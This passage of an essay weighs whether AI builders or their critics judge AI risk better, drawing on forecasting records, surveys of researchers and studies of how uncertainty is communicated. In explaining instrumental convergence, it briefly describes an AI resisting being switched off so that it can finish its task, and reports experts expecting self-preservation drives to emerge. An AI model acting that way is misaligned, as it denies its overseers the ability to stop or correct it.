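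### Judging a critic by old predictions

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction after it comes true, so people look at the forecaster's earlier predictions. Ben Garfinkel did this in 2022 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had probably spent more time thinking about the risks of AI than anyone else and was saying publicly that AI with the wrong goals was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimate more than to that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

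Garfinkel gave six examples and called two of them fairly clear. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The others are easier to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that then rapidly improves itself. Garfinkel pointed out that AI had since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's argument would suggest. He also thought Yudkowsky had overestimated the strength of two sets of arguments about AI risk, and had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

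Garfinkel was open about the weaknesses of his own case. He called the examples "cherry-picked", said he hadn't fully read some of the works he described, and gave about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something. After the discussion he did want to, and wrote that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim about deference and might drop one of the six examples. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

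Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but objected to judging him by counting his misses. He argued that most people with cleaner records had never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He also warned that counting misses rewards people who are quieter and say fewer useful things. Ngo thought the main reason to listen to someone like Yudkowsky was to find out which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky had been among the best in the world at that. If his numbers were too high, people could lower them.

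Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually reliable probabilities. His readers already took the risk seriously, so they needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, showed how much that could matter to a donor. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone makes a difference in only 1 case in 10,000 if there is a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone anyway, but in more than half of cases if that chance is under 50%. Ngo thought that funders shouldn't plug one person's number into a calculation like this. He preferred to divide resources among several coherent views of the future.

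Garfinkel and Ngo were each partly right. A list of six bad predictions can't produce anything like a Brier score, because it leaves out the good ones, and Garfinkel himself said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Hanson's record in the same debate had flaws too, since he had praised an AI project that Garfinkel considers a dead end. But the list is still a good reason not to adopt a near-certain forecast on Yudkowsky's word. It is of little use for judging his arguments, which Garfinkel recommended reading.

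Ngo's warning about quiet people also applies to critics who admit ignorance. The resident has no failed predictions because she has never made any, so listeners shouldn't count that as a good record. Any value she may have to the hearing is the kind Ngo had in mind. She noticed a gap in the report, and someone else can work out how much it matters.

### How audiences react to doubt

*Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (Karmarkar and Tormala, 2010) proposed that the effect of sounding certain depends on the speaker's expertise. This matters to a critic, who might reasonably fear that audiences will just believe whoever sounds most certain. In three experiments, consumers received messages from sources who varied in expertise and in how certain they sounded. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed doubt, and non-experts when they expressed certainty. Karmarkar and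 Tormala suggested that people pay more attention to a speaker who surprises them.

If that were true, admitting doubt would be a good tactic for the engineer and a bad one for the resident. But when Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (*Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, 2024) repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people, they found no sign that the speaker's expertise changed the effect of sounding certain. Sounding certain helped a little overall (*d* = 0.18).

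An effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If one person hears the confident recommendation and another hears the doubtful one, a *d* of 0.18 means there is about a 55% chance that the first person is more persuaded, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For non-experts alone the estimate was 0.10, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.34, so certainty may not have helped them at all. A restaurant matters much less than a dam, but this result gives little reason to think that an honest non-expert can't persuade people.

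The wording of the doubt seems to matter more than the doubt itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

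Researchers found something similar with official statistics. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment version, everyone read that an official report had estimated the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. Some read nothing more, some also read a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings across the three topics:

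| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number quite a lot (*d* = 0.75) and trust in the writers a little (*d* = 0.28). When the researchers repeated this with the unemployment figures, the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number, but not in the writers.

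People can reasonably trust a number less after a vague warning, since "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost anything. But they should also care how large the uncertainty is, and in the second experiment they mostly didn't. People who read that the figure could be "slightly" higher or lower saw it as about as uncertain as those who read that it could be "a lot" higher or lower. Doubling or halving the range also made little difference. Perhaps few people know, without context, whether a margin of 71,000 unemployed people is large.

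A critic of a new technology usually talks about the future, and listeners might judge uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not reduce trust in its source. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain saw figures for current and projected deaths, and ranges again did little to reduce trust, even for the projections. Saying only that there was some uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and the source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who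 saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less.

So audiences tend to rate a speaker lower for statements like "I don't know how likely a larger flood is." The resident could make up a range, but then she would be gaining trust by pretending to know something. She can instead be precise about what she did and didn't find in the report. However, these experiments only tested people and institutions that were supposed to know the answer, and listeners may expect less of a resident.

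### When doubt earns trust

Scientists who seem aware of their limits can gain trust. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research*, Koetke and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,034 people. People trusted a scientist more, and were more likely to believe her research, when she was described as intellectually humble (willing to recognise the limits of her knowledge and change her mind) than when she was described as lacking humility. In most of the experiments, though, participants read about the scientist's humility, which isn't the same as hearing her say "I don't know". She was also still a scientist, so she started with more credibility than the resident has.

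It may also matter who raises the doubt. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes a study in which people trusted scientists more after reading news stories in which the scientists disclosed uncertainty in their own work, though their opinion of the scientists' expertise didn't change. But in a second study of news stories, trust in the medical profession rose when outside researchers raised the doubts. The review also reports that experts seem less credible when they split evenly between opposite answers than when they all agree that the answer is uncertain. At the hearing, the engineer and the geologist might both keep more trust by agreeing that nobody knows about the crack, if that is what they think, than by contradicting each other.

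Admitting doubt can also help preserve a speaker's credibility if they turn out to be wrong. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. But a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. The Brier score works in roughly the same way, penalizing confident mistakes most.

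*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), a randomised trial of messages about COVID-19 vaccines, compared an announcement that sounded certain about how well a vaccine worked with one that gave a range and explained why the answer was uncertain. Sounding certain could help at first, but it could do damage in the long run if the evidence didn't justify it. The trial changed several things about the announcement at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, suggest that health officials say what kind of uncertainty there is and, where it is true, that it comes from a growing body of evidence.

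Experiments that measure trust right after one message will miss this delayed benefit, and so will a one-evening public hearing. If the engineer sounds certain and the resident doesn't, the audience may side with the engineer, and the flood that would show who was right may be decades away.

Listeners also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The preference disappeared when the situation itself was very certain, which makes sense, because being only 70% sure of something obvious doesn't show good judgment. A listener's opinions may also matter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted a fact but not how they reacted to uncertainty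 about it. By contrast, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reported that the reaction depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. If so, supporters and opponents of the dam could react differently to the same "I don't know".

### Critics who think they know

Some critics know little and are sure of a great deal, as builders complain, and there is some evidence that such critics are common. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked a nationally representative sample of American adults how well they understood genetically modified food, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed the food, the lower they tended to score and the better they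 thought they understood the subject. Among the strongest opponents, those who rated their understanding higher tended to score lower.

The researchers found similar results in a second study in the United States, France and Germany, and in a study about gene therapy. They did not find the pattern for climate change, so it isn't true in general of people who disagree with scientists.

The method also has a weakness, because people rated their understanding of genetically modified food but were tested on science and genetics in general. A farmer who knows a lot about seed contracts, weedkillers and what happens when a neighbour's crop spreads might do badly on questions about genes, and so look overconfident in this study. But the test is much more relevant if the farmer claims that the food is poisonous.

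Even without that problem, a pattern across a population can't show whether one critic's objection is sound. When listeners have no other information, it gives them a reason to be wary of someone who strongly opposes the technology and claims to understand it.

The resident's admission may mean that she is open to persuasion by the engineer. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports five studies of how people respond to the opinions of economists and the general public. People often failed to give the economists' opinion more weight than the public's, partly because they overestimated their own knowledge. When the researchers made people feel less knowledgeable, even about a subject other than economics, they moved further towards the economists' opinion. Since the resident already knows that she is no expert, the engineer can go straight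 to explaining how the report dealt with large floods.

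## Are the people who build AI the best judges of its dangers?

A dam engineer is the right person to ask whether a dam will stand, but may not be able to say what will happen to the farms downstream, or whether the town will spread across the flood plain once people feel safe there. Disputes over the dangers of AI involve both kinds of question. When Rodney Brooks complained in 2017 that the people issuing warnings didn't work in AI, he assumed that working in AI equips someone to answer both kinds.

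### Contributing to a field and talking about it

Harry Collins's study of lasers showed that reading the journals isn't enough to make a laser work. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, asked what people need to know to take part in technical decisions. They distinguished three levels of expertise, based on their own experience as sociologists visiting laboratories. A visitor starts with none. After long enough among the scientists, she may gain *interactional expertise*, enough to hold an interesting conversation with them about their work. The third level, *contributory expertise*, is enough to add to the work itself.

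A book review in American Scientist describes interactional expertise as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk", and uses Collins as the example. He spent years among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves and learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he couldn't do the experiments or the mathematics.

A critic with interactional expertise knows which objections engineers have already answered, which gives her a big advantage over the resident at the dam hearing. But few critics have this expertise. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper from the same research programme, concludes that interactional expertise is rarely relevant when citizens intervene in technical disputes, and warns against invoking the idea merely to justify an intervention.

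People can also have contributory expertise without any qualifications. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep and the rainwater behaved there, in some respects better than the government's scientists did.

Collins and Evans would treat a scientist like any other member of the public on technical questions outside the scientist's own specialism. They also observe that people one step away from a research problem tend to be surer of the answer than those working on it, because they hear a simplified account that leaves out most of the doubts.

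Collins and Evans make some allowance for what they call *referred expertise*. Someone who has done research in one field knows what research is like, which helps her manage scientists in a related one. So the head of an AI company who used to train models is not a layperson when the staff describe a new training method. But Collins and Evans think people have often exaggerated how far this expertise extends.

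"Works in AI" covers too many subjects. An engineer who designs faster chips has contributory expertise in chips. Whether people could keep control of a machine much more capable than themselves is a different subject, and AI's effect on wages or elections is another.

### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) defines *epistemic trespassers* as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't have the effects he claimed.

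Pauling's trespassing was easy to spot, but Ballantyne thinks that most trespassing is harder to notice, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. He calls these questions *hybridized*. For example, finding out what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert who answers a hybridized question without some of the relevant evidence or skills has a reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence.

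Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks they rarely succeed. An expert may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is fair to say of astrology, but showing that a field is worthless usually takes some knowledge of it. She may say that her own field's evidence settles the question, but then she has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it. Or she may say that her skills carry over to the other field.

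Skills sometimes carry over to new tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys at a school in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it. But the two shooting tasks were very similar. Ballantyne reports that there are obstacles to transferring skills between different fields, and that people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded. Even an expert whose skills carried over perfectly would lack the other field's evidence.

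Judging how dangerous AI is requires knowledge from many fields. A historian who declares that language models will never be able to reason is making a claim outside their field, about computer science. So is an engineer who declares that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, which is a claim about economics, or who promises that governments would shut down a dangerous system in time, which is a claim about politics. Any of them could be right, but they have less reason to be sure than they would in their own fields.

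Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their competence, not to their investigating those questions. A critic who says she doesn't know how AI works, and then asks what would happen if a safety test missed something, hasn't trespassed. Jensen Huang's claim that there was a "0% chance" the world would end by 2030 needs much more defending. So does Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, although he at least works on keeping AI under control.

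Experts can also avoid judging matters outside their field by making their claims conditional. An AI engineer could say, "If a power company lets this model run a plant, the model will sometimes fail to follow an instruction." Someone who knows power plants could then say how much that matters.

In the blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, Noahpinion asks who gave each group of experts its territory and complains that Ballantyne ignores the good that trespassers may do. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think. They add that a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

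Noahpinion's question about territory is hard to answer for AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, would assign the dangers to AI safety researchers, of whom he is one. He calls most other AI researchers "wrong experts" and compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but not where to put a building's emergency exits. That is a fair point, but he also thinks we should heavily discount what public intellectuals say about AI safety if they lack formal training in safety research. This comes close to the disqualification argument, except that it defers to safety researchers instead of builders. Safety researchers also can't learn from superintelligent machines the way experts on emergency exits have learned from real fires, because nobody has yet been able to study such a machine.

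*Against Conflating Expertise*, a post on an internet forum, similarly argues that a master mechanic in Gutenberg's day would not have been the best person to predict what printing would do to the world, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari may be a better guide to AI's implications than the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. A commenter asked for other cases in which outsiders had predicted an invention's consequences better than its inventors. The reply mentioned the internet and nuclear weapons, but gave no forecasts by inventors and outsiders to compare. The commenter was right to ask for examples, because historians may be no better than mechanics at predicting social change.

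*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) helps show which kinds of knowledge the dispute depends on. It used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular interview show, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and similar risks. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

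Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that persuaded them. But if the pattern holds more widely, it weakens the builders' claim to be the best judges, because the two sides disagree least about current systems, which the builders know better than anyone. That knowledge should still help answer some causal questions, such as how a particular training method affects a model.

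### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Researchers can test part of Yampolskiy's complaint by asking AI experts what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The survey received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers.

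Field asked the experts how well they knew several technical terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goals are. For example, an AI given a harmless task might resist being switched off because it can't finish the task if it's off. This is a basic idea in AI safety, but 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well.

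Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with other safety terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, and 58% had at most heard of *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people. But 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a term from machine learning theory, so not knowing a term doesn't necessarily make someone a poor judge of the field.

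Some experts also seem to accept the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

A large majority, 77%, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Beyond that, safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else. These are average ratings, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

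| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The experts who were least familiar with safety concepts tended to be the least worried. For example, 41% of those who didn't know scalable oversight well thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who did. Field suggests that scepticism about the dangers may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

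The survey is too weak to establish that. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work. Their column in the table probably describes only seven people, because all nine of its average ratings are what seven people would produce (1.57, for instance, is 11 divided by 7). The 15% who knew scalable oversight but trusted the off switch were three or four people.

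The link between knowledge and worry was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. The safety researchers, for their part, knew slightly less than the others about machine learning.

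Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) suggested this explanation for a larger correlation (0.47) among participants in the blog's online experiment. Participants also read essays about AI risk. Their concern rose by an average of 0.5 points overall, and by 0.8 points among the roughly 1,000 who had started with only "a little familiarity" with the idea. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

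So reading can change minds a little. In a similar test, Field gave each expert one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect. If experts were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one might expect a bigger change, although under five minutes of reading is too little to learn a field.

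### Why the best-read people might agree anyway

The economist Philip Trammell has described how the people who know an argument best can end up believing it whether or not it's true. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his explanation at length. People who hear an unusual claim listen to a first round of arguments. Those who are unconvinced leave, while the others stay for a second round, and so on. After several rounds, nearly everyone still listening is a believer, because the later arguments reached only people whom the earlier ones had persuaded.

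Suppose 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and 80% of readers, at random, accept each step. The other 20% stop reading there.

| Step | People who read it | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 |

Of the 410 people who read the whole argument, 80% believe the conclusion. But if all 1,000 had been made to read to the end, only 328 would have accepted every step, and about two-thirds would have rejected the conclusion. The believers can also tell each sceptic that most people accept the step she rejected. All of this would be the same whether the conclusion were true or false.

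This could produce a correlation like Field's even if reading the safety literature never changed anyone's mind after the first step. It also weakens the common reply to sceptics that everyone who has studied the subject properly is worried. Noosphere89 also quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who argues that a movement whose early arguments are bad, or whose leader is rude, may face fewer refutations of its later arguments because the people who would have refuted them left early.

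AI builders may also be self-selected. A student who becomes convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone has a good reason not to take a job making it more powerful, unless she hopes to make it safer from the inside. If many such students choose other careers, those who become builders will be less worried on average than everyone who considered the job, even if the work taught them nothing about AI's dangers.

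A commenter called Raemon replied that people can judge the quality of critics' answers instead of counting critics. Raemon had been slow to accept the case for AI risk, knowing that a clever argument can be convincing and false. Over about four years, Raemon read replies from critics, including Robin Hanson, and thought they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. More recently, Raemon has found critics who address most of those points. None of them convinced Raemon that the risk is small, but some offered other perspectives on the problem that might change what people should do about it.

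Raemon is right that a bad answer from a well-informed critic is some evidence for the argument, and Noosphere89 agreed but thought the evidence was limited. The people most motivated to judge the critics have often already accepted every step of the argument. A critic who rejects step 2 will tend to look confused to someone who found it convincing. An undecided reader would be a better judge, as would a sceptic who has read everything.

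Researchers can also stop people from leaving early. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months working through their disagreement together but reached little agreement. The sceptics can't have remained sceptical just because they hadn't heard the arguments, but people chosen for their strong views may be hard to persuade whichever side is right.

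### Who has predicted AI better?

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters gave AI a much lower chance of causing human extinction than the experts did, and the arguments did little to narrow the difference.

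By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups. On four questions about AI, these were the chances they had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
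| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts came closer on all four, but they were surprised too. If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by admitting they didn't know and saying "50%" every time. Always saying "50%" isn't a good policy in general, since it would have done very badly on questions about rare disasters that never happened.

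The superforecasters came closer on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. With so few questions, it's hard to say whether the AI experts understood something the superforecasters didn't or were just more optimistic about technology in a field that happened to move fast.

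Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The most accurate forecasters did not lean toward any one view of the long-term risks, so this record can't show who is right about extinction.

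In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right on most of the tests covered, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that forecasters were about right on test scores in 2025, but that they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. This is only one year's evidence, but it fits the idea that predicting what a model can do and predicting how people will respond to it are different skills.

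*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from leaders of AI companies. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by June 2026, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

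There is some reason, then, to listen to specialists on the speed of progress, including the builders who expected it to be fast. But a builder who correctly predicts how soon a machine will arrive may still be wrong about whether anyone will be able to control it.

### What builders admit they don't know

Some builders say they don't understand their own products. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn this and are right to be concerned. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. Amodei compared training a modern AI model to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions, but they don't design the structure that develops inside the model, and they can't say precisely why it produces one word rather than another.

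Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These admissions don't disqualify the builders from judging AI, just as the resident's admission didn't invalidate her question about floods. A rule that disqualified people for not knowing how a technology works would exclude the builders too. They still know a lot about how their models behave in tests, but their admissions undercut any assurance that depends on understanding the model, such as a promise that it will behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

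### Private knowledge and private interests

Builders also know things that outsiders can't find out. A company can study its models before the public sees them. It knows what went wrong in training and has unpublished test results, while most outsiders can only try the finished product. This is a good reason to believe a builder over a critic when they disagree about what an unreleased model can do.

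People who build an AI model usually have a financial reason to say that it is safe. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' and executives' careers, funding and stock options may depend on AI development continuing unobstructed. He compares them to oil companies that rejected public concerns about climate change "despite knowing better". In that comparison, the companies' private knowledge made their reassurances worse, because the public couldn't see what they were leaving out. Safety researchers also have a stake, since they might lose funding and attention if everyone decided that AI was harmless.

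Some made-up numbers show how private knowledge and financial interest work against each other. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The company runs private tests that give the right answer 90% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or not. It then announces either that the model is safe or that it's dangerous. If the company hides some of its bad results by announcing that the model is safe, outsiders who know how often it does this should revise their estimate as follows:

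| Share of bad results the company hides | Chance of danger after "it's safe" | Chance of danger after "it's dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 69% |
| Half | 13% | 69% |
| All | 20% | The company never says this |

An honest company's reassurance that its AI is safe is strong evidence. If the company hides half its bad test results, its reassurance is much weaker evidence, but still better than one from an outsider who has never seen the tests. If it hides all of them, its reassurance is no evidence at all, however good the tests are.

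Warnings keep their full value in this example, because hiding bad results makes warnings rarer but no less reliable. They lose some of that value if the company sometimes invents a danger, perhaps to make its product sound powerful or to encourage regulations that smaller rivals can't afford.

Outsiders don't know how much a company hides, so they can't tell which row of the table applies. They learn more from someone who has seen the evidence and has less to gain from the answer, such as an independent tester who can publish without the company's permission or a former employee who has sold their shares.

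## If nobody knows what a technology will do, who has to prove their case?

An independent tester can find out what an AI model does today, but nobody can test what AI will have done to the world in thirty years. On that question, a builder may know no more than a critic. The dam hearing could reach the same point if the engineer conceded that nobody knows how large a flood the river can produce. Neither the engineer nor the resident could then prove whether the dam would hold, but the town would still have to decide whether to build it.

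A tie like this goes against whichever side has the *burden of proof*, the duty to make one's case or lose. On Locke's view, the resident needn't agree with the engineer just because she has no better estimate, but the town still has to decide what to do.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first published in March 2023, that nobody can predict a radical technology's long-run effects. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would change. He thought that people who reason their way to expecting extinction from AI are under "an illusion of predictability". He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

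Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do.

Alexander tried several versions of Cowen's argument and had trouble finding a strong one. In one version, AI might do a hundred different things, only one of which is killing everyone, so the chance of that is 1%. But by the same reasoning, aliens approaching Earth might be missionaries, or scientists, or on their way to colonize Venus, and anyone with enough imagination could make the chance of an attack as small as they liked. In another version, a danger that nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors saying there was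 no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

The third version relies on the record of earlier technologies and is harder to dismiss. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a rule from the mathematician Laplace for learning from a record like this. If something has happened N times in a row, the chance that it happens again is:

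(N + 1) / (N + 2)

By Laplace's rule, a hundred harmless inventions would give a 101/102 chance that the next one is harmless too, which leaves about a 1% chance of extinction. Alexander instead counts the times a humanlike species has given rise to a more intelligent one. He says this has happened about a dozen times, and each time the newcomer wiped out its predecessor, so the same rule gives a 93% chance that the next one will too. Both counts have some merit, and Laplace's rule doesn't determine which one applies to AI, so somebody has to argue that AI is more like a printing press or more like a new species.

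Another weakness of the record of inventions is that nobody would be alive to count one that had killed everyone. The record is still some evidence that inventions don't often threaten to kill everyone, because if they did, some would probably have killed half of humanity, and none has.

Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander's reply doesn't discuss. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He thinks that the long period of stability Americans are used to is ending anyway, that AI could help with other threats to humanity, and that China may lead if the United States waits. Similarly, if the valley already floods every few years, the engineer could argue that refusing to build a dam there is also a risk.

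This is a proper answer, because it compares one uncertain future with another. But it requires predictions. Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, and doesn't think countries could agree to slow down. He allows that people can make imperfect short-term forecasts, which may cover his claim about countries. His claim that the good will outweigh the bad is about the long-run effects of a radical technology, which he says nobody can foresee.

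Cowen also warns that thinking about the future for a long time makes people gloomy, because "boom!" is easier to describe than all the ways a complicated society might cope. He may well be right, and worried people should probably lower their estimates of the danger somewhat, though this doesn't establish by how much. Cowen still supported work on making AI safe, and had funded some.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

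Alexander claimed that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the made-up "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who gives another number needs a specific reason. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

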